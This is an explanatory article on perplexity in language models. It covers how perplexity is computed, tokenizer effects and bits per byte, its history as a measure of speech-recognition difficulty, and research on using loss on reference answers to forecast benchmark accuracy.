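# Perplexity as a measure of a language model's certainty and of how easy a task is

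## What perplexity measures and how it came to stand for difficulty

Perplexity measures how much probability a language model gives, on average, to the words in a text. The higher the probability, the lower the perplexity. Speech researchers at IBM introduced it in the 1970s to compare the difficulty of recognition tasks, and it later became the standard way to compare language models. Researchers now also use the perplexity of single answers as a sign of how certain a model is or how easy a task is for it.

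### From token probabilities to one number

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and the full set of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. To score an existing text, the program feeds the text in and records the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position.

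Suppose a model is given the opening "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the continuation is "Paris, France". A typical tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) would split the continuation into three tokens: "Paris", the comma and "France". Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The comma gets only 0.5 because a full stop would fit equally well. Multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole continuation, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Such products shrink as a text gets longer, so we correct for length by taking the geometric mean, here the cube root of 0.36, which is 0.711. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 1 / 0.711 = 1.41.

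For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, the general formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given everything before it. The logarithms give the same result as the roots and products above, and they keep a computer from having to store vanishingly small numbers. In the example the three negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223. Their average is 0.341, and exp(0.341) is again 1.41. The average itself, before the exponential, is the log-perplexity, which machine-learning papers usually call the cross-entropy loss. About two thirds of it comes from the comma.

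A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 corresponds to certainty. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a toy language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in the language. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, and its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89. Any of the three words can still come next, but "red" is far more likely than the others. This is why textbooks describe perplexity as a weighted branching factor.

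Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and scored them on the same 1.5 million words from that newspaper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the preceding word had 170, and the one that used the two preceding words had 109. Any difficulty inherent in the text was the same for all three, so the differences came from the models. Perplexity also depends on the training data. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) point out in *Language Models* that a value very close to 1 on supposedly new text is a reason to check whether the text was in the training data.

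Perplexity is easily confused with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The formula for entropy is −Σ p(w) ln p(w), with the sum over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another. The entropy at that position is 0.325, and its exponential is 1.38. Both figures stay the same whichever token follows, whereas the perplexity of the next token is 1.11 if the likely token follows and 10 if the unlikely one does. The two measures would agree on average if text followed the model's own probabilities, but real text does not. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) found a rank correlation of only −0.38 between a word's probability and the entropy at its position, across all the words in a set of broadcast news transcripts.

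In theory, a model's log-perplexity over a long text cannot fall below the true entropy of the source that produced the text. Any excess over that entropy comes from the model's imperfect predictions. A high perplexity can therefore mean that the text is unpredictable for anyone or that this model predicts it badly, and perplexity alone does not distinguish these causes.

### Different tokenizers and bits per byte

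Jurafsky and Martin warn that two perplexities are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. Perplexity depends on N, the number of tokens, which can change with the vocabulary. Suppose a second model's tokenizer cuts "Paris" into "Par" and "is", and the probabilities of these two pieces multiply to 0.9. Both models then assign the continuation the same total probability, 0.36. But the second model divides the continuation into four tokens instead of three, so its perplexity is 1.29 (the inverse of the fourth root of 0.36) rather than 1.41, even though its prediction is no better.

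The effect is large enough to reverse the rankings of real models. Taylor and McCoy ran 18 models on one standard text, WikiText-2. Llama 3's tokenizer split it into 288,768 tokens and Mixtral's split it into 328,704, about 14% more. They then recalculated every perplexity as if each model had used Llama 3's token count. Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity rose from 4.10 to 4.99, an increase of 21.6%, while Gemma 3 27B's rose only from 4.74 to 4.90. The adjustment moved Mixtral from clearly ahead of Gemma to slightly behind it.

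The usual remedy is to divide by something that no tokenizer can change. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes one. Bits per byte is the total negative log-probability of a text, in base 2, divided by its number of bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from the ordinary loss:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (log-perplexity / ln 2)

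Both models in the example give "Paris, France" a probability of 0.36, which is 1.47 bits. The phrase takes 14 bytes, counting the space before each word, so both models score 0.105 bits per byte. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) argues for this measure because the number of bytes is a property of the raw text. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM had already reported a result per character, 1.75 bits, in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), and offered it as a benchmark for others to beat.

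Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tested it on models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits because the probability is spread over more tokens, but the text is also cut into fewer tokens. The two effects do not cancel. Bits per byte was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. When they scored such models on the correct option letters of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed at 22.95% while bits per byte ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 depending on the vocabulary.

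Trained models gave a less extreme version of the same result. Across models that used 85 different tokenizers but the same network design and training documents, the correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's text and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics. The models had similar abilities, and their scores varied little more than those from repeated runs of a single model would, so a strong correlation was unlikely. Still, a small difference in bits per byte between two tokenizers is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

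Comparisons between languages need even more care, because scripts differ in how many bytes they use per character. Khmer characters typically take three bytes and Latin letters one, so the same total probability for the same content gives a lower figure per byte in Khmer. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) recommends comparing the total negative log-probability of sentences with the same meaning, without dividing by length. Of the six measures it tested on 50 models in ten languages, only this total did not correlate strongly with the length of the text in characters, bytes or tokens.

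### A measure of difficulty for speech recognition

Perplexity has been linked to difficulty since its first years. In the 1970s, speech recognizers worked with small artificial languages, and their builders needed a way to compare the difficulty of recognition tasks. The obvious measure was vocabulary size, and another was the branching factor, the number of words that can come next. Neither takes account of how likely each word is. Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker (1977) used counterexamples to show that both measures fail, and proposed perplexity as "a more appropriate measure of equivalent choice".

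Figures from Jelinek and his colleagues for three recognition tasks show that perplexity can rank difficulty differently from vocabulary size and branching factor. CMU-AIX05 had 1,011 words and a dynamic branching factor of 35, while IBM-Raleigh had 250 words and a branching factor of 7.32. By both measures CMU-AIX05 should be harder, but its perplexity per word was lower, at 6.41 against 7.74. They added that perplexity "too has certain weaknesses", a caveat that later users often dropped.

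Their measure was the exponential of the entropy of the task's language. When a grammar came without probabilities, they assigned the ones that gave the highest entropy. Researchers later moved to measuring the perplexity of a particular model on a particular test text, using the formula given earlier. The EAGLES handbook (1997), a reference work on speech technology, distinguishes the two because the entropy version assumes exact knowledge of the true probabilities. Its rule for difficulty is that a smaller perplexity goes with a lower error rate, "as a first approximation".

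The approximation is good when only the language model changes. Mark Liberman described an experiment like this in Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* (2013). Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen kept the recordings and the acoustic model fixed and tested four language models with perplexities of 58, 110, 742 and 4,987. The word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words, were 5.1%, 7.4%, 32.8% and 69.2%, respectively. Clarkson and Robinson found a correlation of 0.955 between perplexity and word error rate across 50 language models on one broadcast news task.

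Between tasks the rule is much less reliable. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a lecture slide with figures from around 2000, sets the two side by side for seven kinds of speech:

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 11 | 11 | about 0% |
| Spoken letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Naval database queries | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Air travel queries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
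| Wall Street Journal | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversational speech | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

Conversation had roughly half the perplexity of the Wall Street Journal but twice the error rate. Letters and digits had a lower perplexity than the naval queries but twice the error rate. The slide includes a formula from William Fisher of the US standards institute NIST, which estimates the error rate as −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity). For a perplexity of 125, it gives about 33%, close to the figure for conversation. For a perplexity of 225, it gives about 38%, more than double the actual error rate on the Wall Street Journal.

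A lecture slide is weak evidence, and the perplexities on this one come from different vocabularies. In a journal review, *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) considered perplexity a much better predictor of difficulty than vocabulary size, but his own figures show that tasks of similar perplexity can differ more than sixfold in error rate. Read business news had perplexities of 45 to 160 and a best error rate of 6.6%, while telephone conversations had perplexities of 80 to 150 and an error rate of 43%. Because the ranges overlap, these figures do not confirm that conversation had the lower perplexity.

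In an experiment by Mitch Weintraub that the review describes, speakers held spontaneous conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The words were the same both times, so a given language model would assign them the same perplexity, but the recognizer got 52.6% of the words wrong in the spontaneous version and 28.8% in the read one.

A speech recognizer looks for the word sequence that maximizes the language model's probability of the words multiplied by the acoustic model's probability of the sound given those words. Perplexity measures only the language model's part, so a model with lower perplexity can still be more likely to cause errors. *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* (Ueberla, 1997) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. One language model gives "are", "bar", "cookie" and "dinner" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives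 them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. When a speaker says "bar", which sounds much like "are", the first model has the lower perplexity because it gives "bar" a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.2. But it is more likely to cause an error, because it gives "are" an even higher probability. The risk of error depends on how much more probable the language model makes the right word than the words a recognizer could plausibly confuse with it.

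Perplexity doesn't measure that margin, since it uses only the probabilities of the words that occur. Clarkson and Robinson built two language models with the same perplexity, 134.4, on the same task, and their error rates were 37.9% and 39.3%. That difference is small compared with the one between reading and conversation. So perplexity was a good though imperfect guide to errors within a single task, and its large failures came when it was used to compare tasks.

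### Two answers to score, and three ways to check the score

Modern studies apply the same formula to answers in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to score a reference answer, which is a known correct answer from an outside source such as a benchmark's answer key. The researcher appends it to the question and reads off the probability of each of its tokens, without the model generating anything. The second is to score an own answer, which is one the model has generated, using the same model's probabilities.

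A model's own answer can have a low perplexity even when the reference answer has a high one. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives a probability of 0.7 to "Sydney" and 0.2 to "Canberra", each a single token. The reference answer, "Canberra", has a perplexity of 5. The model's most likely answer, "Sydney", is wrong but has a perplexity of 1.43. The first figure measures how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, while the second measures how strongly it favoured its own. The perplexity of a model's own answer tends to be low whether or not the answer is correct, because generation selects likely tokens.

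Scoring a reference answer requires someone to know the answer already, so it suits testing models and forecasting how later ones will perform. For these purposes, researchers often use the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the reference answer divided by its length, usually in bytes. A model's own answer can be scored without a reference, even when a user asks something new and wants to know how far to trust the reply.

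Whether such a score is any good is a separate matter, and three terms recur in the evidence.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives 80% probability are right. Perplexity is not a probability of being right, and there is no obvious way to turn it into one. In the Eiffel Tower example, the candidates would be the probability of the exact wording (0.36) and the geometric mean probability per token (0.711), but neither is the probability that the tower is in Paris.

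AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a score ranks answers. It is the chance that the score rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score can do well on AUROC and still be badly calibrated. If every right answer gets 60% confidence and every wrong one gets 55%, the ranking is perfect, but the percentages don't match how often the answers are right. Conversely, a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right four times in five is calibrated overall, but its AUROC is 0.5.

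Pass rate is the share of a model's sampled attempts at a task that are correct. If a model attempts a problem ten times and succeeds seven times, its pass rate is 70%. Pass rate directly measures what people usually mean when they call a task easy for a model, but it requires repeated runs and a way to check the results.

### What the step to "easy" or "certain" assumes

A low perplexity means, by definition, that a model gave high average probability to the tokens of one text in one context. To conclude from it that a task is easy, or that the model is certain of a correct answer, one has to assume the following:

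- The text that received the score is the answer that matters for the task.
- The model does not split its probability among several correct answers, or among several wordings of the same answer.
- The average over all tokens reflects the tokens that decide whether the answer is right.
- The model's probabilities agree with how often it is in fact right.
- The model's familiarity with the text comes from skill at the task and not from memory of the answer.
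- The context, including the instructions and any examples before the answer, is the same in every comparison.

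## Perplexity on a known correct answer as a forecast of success

Before paying to train a large language model, developers usually estimate how well it will do at a task by training much smaller models and extrapolating from their results. Accuracy is often useless for this, because small models may score no better than chance on a hard test. But the probability that a small model gives to the correct answer can rise steadily while its accuracy stays flat, so researchers measure that probability instead.

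Papers on forecasting use "loss" and "perplexity" for scores on three different kinds of text, and each kind supports a different forecast:

- Loss on generic text, such as web pages, is a fair guide to relative success among models that share their training data. It is a weak guide among models that don't.
- Loss on a reference answer (the task loss) can forecast accuracy on that task for a larger model with the same design and training data, sometimes to within two percentage points.
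- Loss on a full worked solution helps with reasoning tasks that small models almost never get right. It works well for choosing training data, but it ranked finished models from different developers poorly.

### Why accuracy hides early progress

Suppose a task requires one exact answer of 20 tokens, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. The answer's perplexity is 2, and a sampled attempt succeeds about once in a million tries (0.5²⁰). If more training raises each probability to 0.8, the perplexity falls to 1.25, but the success rate is still only 1.2%. At 0.95 per token, the perplexity is 1.05 and the success rate is 36%. Someone who tracked only accuracy would see almost nothing for a long time and then a sudden jump. (The example leaves out paraphrases of the reference answer, which many tasks would also accept.)

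Multiple-choice tests also hide progress. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other, so that probability can rise a long way before the score changes.

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), Koh, Suk and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on the competition mathematics problems of MATH500. The model had 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). As training went on, accuracy was noisy and even drifted downwards, while the log-perplexity of the reference solutions fell smoothly.

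Many researchers now report bits per byte on the correct answer for this reason. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) does so for all 19 of its test tasks, because models of the size it studies often score near chance on multiple-choice questions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) does so for school mathematics, trivia and programming.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They defined signal as how far apart different models score on a benchmark, and noise as how much one model's score moves between checkpoints near the end of training. Noise can be large. For example, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. They then checked how often the better of two training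 datasets for small models was also the better one for large models. Replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer improved this agreement on 90% of the benchmarks and reduced the error of numerical forecasts on 73%.

### From model size to task loss to accuracy

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, turned task loss into a forecasting method with two steps. The first step predicts a model's task loss from its size and the amount of training data:

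L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The five constants A, B, α, β and E come from fitting the formula to small models.

The second step converts task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

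accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The curve runs between the levels b and a + b, L₀ is the loss at its midpoint, and k sets how steep it is. An S shape makes sense because a weak model scores near chance, a strong model approaches 100%, and most of the change happens in between. With invented values for a four-option test (a = −0.75, b = 1, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8), accuracy rises only from 28% to 38% when the loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0, but from 38% to 62.5% when the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

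Bhagia and colleagues set out to forecast the performance of two models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They first trained a "ladder" of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained four versions of each size, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the computation used to train the two large ones.

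To test a model, they scored the text of each answer option as a continuation of the question and counted the option with the lowest loss per byte as the model's answer. They avoided the more familiar format, in which the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, because models with fewer than several billion parameters cannot yet answer that way. They fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from the ladder's checkpoints, plus one artificial point at zero loss and perfect accuracy.

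The forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both targets on four tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues), PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social situations). Across all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D, without task loss in between, gave an average error of over 30 points. The table gives relative errors, so a forecast of 45% for a true accuracy of 50% would count as a 10% error.

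| Task | Loss, 7B | Accuracy from true loss, 7B | Both steps, 7B | Both steps, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
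| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The errors arise at different steps on different tasks. On ARC-Easy, the error came mainly from the first step, which predicted too high a loss and so led to too low an accuracy forecast. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was nearly exact but the sigmoid was inaccurate, and on ARC-Challenge both steps failed. Errors can also partly cancel, as on Social IQa, so a good accuracy forecast doesn't prove that both steps were accurate.

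Noise accounts for part of the difference between tasks. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, the size of this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter target. A developer can therefore estimate, before training the large model, which forecasts to distrust. The number of questions in a task also matters, and OpenBookQA has only 500.

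Loss on generic text sometimes worked better than task loss as the intermediate quantity. Replacing task loss with loss on C4, a large collection of web pages, reduced the prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%. But it raised the error for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%. They suggest that C4 may happen to cover subjects similar to those in some of the tasks, and they recommend task loss as the safer general choice.

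The ladder models had the same architecture and training data mix as the targets, so the method forecasts how a larger version of the same model will perform. It does not compare models from different developers. The method also extended to a target with 32 billion parameters, where its errors were larger but roughly the same tasks were easy or hard to predict.

### How a rival option can break the link

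Task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, whereas accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities of all the options. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives an example with four options in which C is correct, so the probabilities of A, B and D don't affect the loss.

A model can therefore improve on the reference answer and get worse at the question. Suppose each option is a single token, and further training changes the probabilities like this:

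| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Strongest rival | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Other two options together | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All tokens that are not options | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Perplexity of the right option | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Option with the highest probability | right one | rival |

Training has moved probability from irrelevant tokens to plausible answers. The correct answer became more probable, so its perplexity fell by a third. But the rival wrong answer gained more probability, and the model now picks it.

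Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, showed that this happens widely enough to make forecasts unreliable. They examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and the compute used to train them, at each stage of turning a probability into a grade.

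They began with the log-probability of the right option. On ARC-Challenge, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. They then divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options, which in the example above would give 0.50 before the extra training and 0.375 after it. With this measure, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. The last step, marking each answer right or wrong, weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

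If the right option has more than half of the probability shared among the options, the model must pick it, because no other option can have more. Below half, whether the model picks it depends on how the rest is divided. In one of their examples, the right option on a four-way question has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has all of it.

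Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Shifting probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them is close in probability to the right option, so gains on some questions may not offset losses on others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on each option's probability, didn't restore the lost correlation.

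The ladder forecasts still worked, probably because the fitted sigmoid already includes the average effect of the wrong options. It would do so if small and large models trained on the same data divide probability among those options in similar ways. The forecast would then fail when a larger model gives a particular wrong answer more probability than the smaller models did, or when someone reuses the curve for a model with different training data.

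Including the wrong options in the loss has not reliably improved forecasts. When Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of task loss that does this, their forecast error for the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 18.3%, although forecasts for some other tasks improved. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options both tend to rise as compute increases, which gives some hope for this approach. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

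### Loss on generic text

Developers already record a model's loss on ordinary text during training, so it would be convenient if the loss alone predicted success on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), performance closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential.

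The other 28 tasks were irregular. On some, models got worse as their loss on generic text fell, or got better and then worse. On others there was no trend, or too much noise to see one. Others had "breakthrough" curves, which stay flat and then rise sharply. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks with a simple linear trend, and a more flexible curve might fit some of the rest. It is also based on loss on generic text, so it does not contradict the ladder forecasts, which use the loss on each task's own answers.

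The choice of generic text also affected the conclusions. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on program code, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which training collection looked better.

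The trend also depended on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, it was clear in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the other set showed a clear trend.

Later results are more favourable for models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have equal capabilities when they have equal loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* has results consistent with this finding. Its runs, across several model sizes and several ways of stretching limited training data, all fell on a single curve when plotted against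 loss on held-out text.

Although models with equal loss perform equally well on a task, the curve relating loss to performance can still bend suddenly. A developer can use loss to tell which of the models already trained is better, but not to predict the shape of the curve at losses no model has reached yet.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues also found that poor tuning accounts for some failed forecasts from small models. Tuning means choosing training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they couldn't fit a reliable trend in loss. With 256 combinations, they fit an accurate trend using models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so tuning them badly can produce a false trend or hide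 a real one.

Averaging over a whole text also loses information, because not every token is relevant to a given task. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) learned a weight for each token so that the weighted loss would predict benchmark scores. Their predictions had a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. But they needed the benchmark scores of many existing models to learn the weights, so the forecast no longer depends on loss alone.

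*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its accuracy earlier in training and the probabilities of 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. A sigmoid based on average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future loss. The sigmoid's errors were about four times as large on model families it had not been fitted to as on new runs of models it had been fitted to.

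The individual token probabilities explain only part of that advantage. A version of the network that was given only earlier accuracies, without any losses, also beat the sigmoid on nine of the ten tasks for which Hu and colleagues give separate results. When a model already scores above chance, its past accuracy can be a better basis for a forecast than its average loss.

Generic loss can even be a worse predictor than guessing. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each one, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. When they compared the variants in pairs, perplexity before fine-tuning correctly predicted which would be better afterward in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task. Guessing would give 50%.

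The variants were trained on different data, some to predict the next token and others to fill in missing passages. Ordinary perplexity probably favoured the models trained on next-token prediction, whether or not that training helped after fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues calculated perplexity on missing passages instead, it picked the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs. The variants were all the same size, so the comparison left out the large differences in scale that make perplexity look reliable in other studies.

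### Training on the task before testing

Models from different developers were trained on different amounts of material that resembles a given benchmark, so a model may do badly because the format is unfamiliar rather than because it is weak. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to separate these two causes by fine-tuning every model on the same examples of a task before testing.

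They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks. To measure perplexity, they collected Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, all from 2025. The models were older than the texts, so none could have memorized them. They ranked the models by bits per byte on each collection and compared that ranking with the one on each benchmark.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, τ between the perplexity and benchmark rankings averaged 0.48, so about 74% of pairs came out in the same order. When they first fine-tuned the models on both the benchmark and the text collection, average τ rose to 0.74, or about 87% of pairs. When they averaged the perplexities into one ranking and the benchmark scores into another,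 τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84 with fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, perplexity on generic text predicted a benchmark's ranking of the models almost as well as another benchmark did. The average τ between two benchmark rankings was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Much of the disagreement between perplexity and benchmarks comes from differences in how well training had prepared the models for particular tests.

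For base models, which have trained only to predict text, perplexity rankings from before fine-tuning still had an average τ of 0.78 with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51. That training tends to improve models' benchmark scores but worsen their perplexity on generic text.

Together, the base-model study and the one by Zeng and colleagues suggest that generic perplexity can separate strong base models from weak ones but is unreliable for choosing among close competitors. The 61 base models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models tend to have both lower perplexity and better results. Zeng and colleagues found that perplexity failed on a harder test, which compared models of one size with deliberately different training objectives.

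Training before testing measures what a model can achieve after adaptation, which is what someone planning to fine-tune it needs to know. Anyone using the model as released still needs the ordinary benchmark score, because a model that has never learned a task's format will fail at the task in practice, no matter how low its perplexity on Wikipedia is.

### Scoring a full worked solution

Reasoning tasks are especially hard to forecast from small models, because a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. A worked solution has many more tokens to score than the final answer alone, and a model that couldn't have produced the solution can still assign each step a fairly high probability given the earlier steps.

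The choice of correct solution affects both the size of the loss and how noisy it is. Koh and colleagues found that loss on the reference solution fell smoothly only on benchmarks whose references resemble ordinary text. On benchmarks with unusual references, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. Stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct." can cause this noise, since they are rare in training data and unrelated to the mathematics. Replacing the benchmarks' own references with reasoning written by a leading model reduced a 1-billion-parameter model's average loss across five reasoning benchmarks by 74.7%.

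Their method, rBridge, also gives more weight to tokens that the leading model was sure of:

token score = −ln p(token, small model) × weight

Each token's weight is the leading model's probability for it, averaged over its letters so that the two models can have different tokenizers. The researchers then rescale the weights within the solution. Suppose the small model gives a probability of 0.2 to a number in a calculation and 0.1 to a line break. Their unweighted losses are 1.61 and 2.30, so the line break counts for more. If the leading model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.3, their weighted losses before rescaling are 1.53 and 0.69, so the number counts for more.

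Koh and colleagues designed rBridge for small base models. In one test, they used it to rank 25 training datasets with models of at most 98 million parameters, and it put 80.8% of pairs in the same order as the results of 1.2-billion-parameter models. Other measures needed at least 100 times as much computation to do equally well. In another test, rBridge scores from a 1-billion-parameter model tracked the accuracy of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on six reasoning benchmarks better, on average, than six alternatives did.

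Ranking finished models from different developers is another problem, and here likelihood did badly. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered competition mathematics, programming contests, graduate-level science and broad professional knowledge. Three strong models wrote the expert solutions, and the researchers kept the wrong ones as well as the right ones. They then compared each ranking with the true order using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

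| Score | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on generic web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge on expert solutions | 0.33 |
| One statistic on expert solutions | 0.54 |
| Three statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 statistics combined | 0.81 |

The 80 statistics combine ten measurements at each token with eight ways of weighting them. The measurements include log-perplexity, the entropy of the model's prediction, the rank of the expert's token in that prediction, and whether that token was among the top one, two, three or five candidates. Some weightings emphasize rare tokens or tokens where the model was uncertain. Computing the statistics requires running the model once over the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, without generating any text.

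When Patel and colleagues needed a single statistic, they most often chose how frequently the model's top candidate matched the expert's token, with extra weight for rare tokens. This statistic shows whether the model ranks the expert's token above every alternative, which the probability of that token alone does not. No single statistic was best everywhere, and even the best one, chosen with full knowledge of the results, reached an average correlation of only 0.62.

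The gap between 0.36 and 0.81 overstates the benefit of scoring expert solutions instead of other text. The researchers fitted the combined ranking to the results of 60% of the models on four of the benchmarks, then tested it with all 18 models on the other two. The ranking therefore used many of the same models' scores on other benchmarks, whereas generic loss and rBridge used no scores. Choosing a single statistic also relied on those scores. The method suits a developer who has results on some benchmarks and wants to rank models on one that is too expensive to run, but it can't replace benchmarks where no results exist.

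Patel and colleagues tested a single statistic for choosing training data on the same 25 datasets that Koh and colleagues had used. They scored expert solutions by how often the expert's token was among the small model's top five candidates, giving more weight to common tokens. This method ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to train the 1-billion-parameter target model. Matching that result using the small models' benchmark accuracy would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation.

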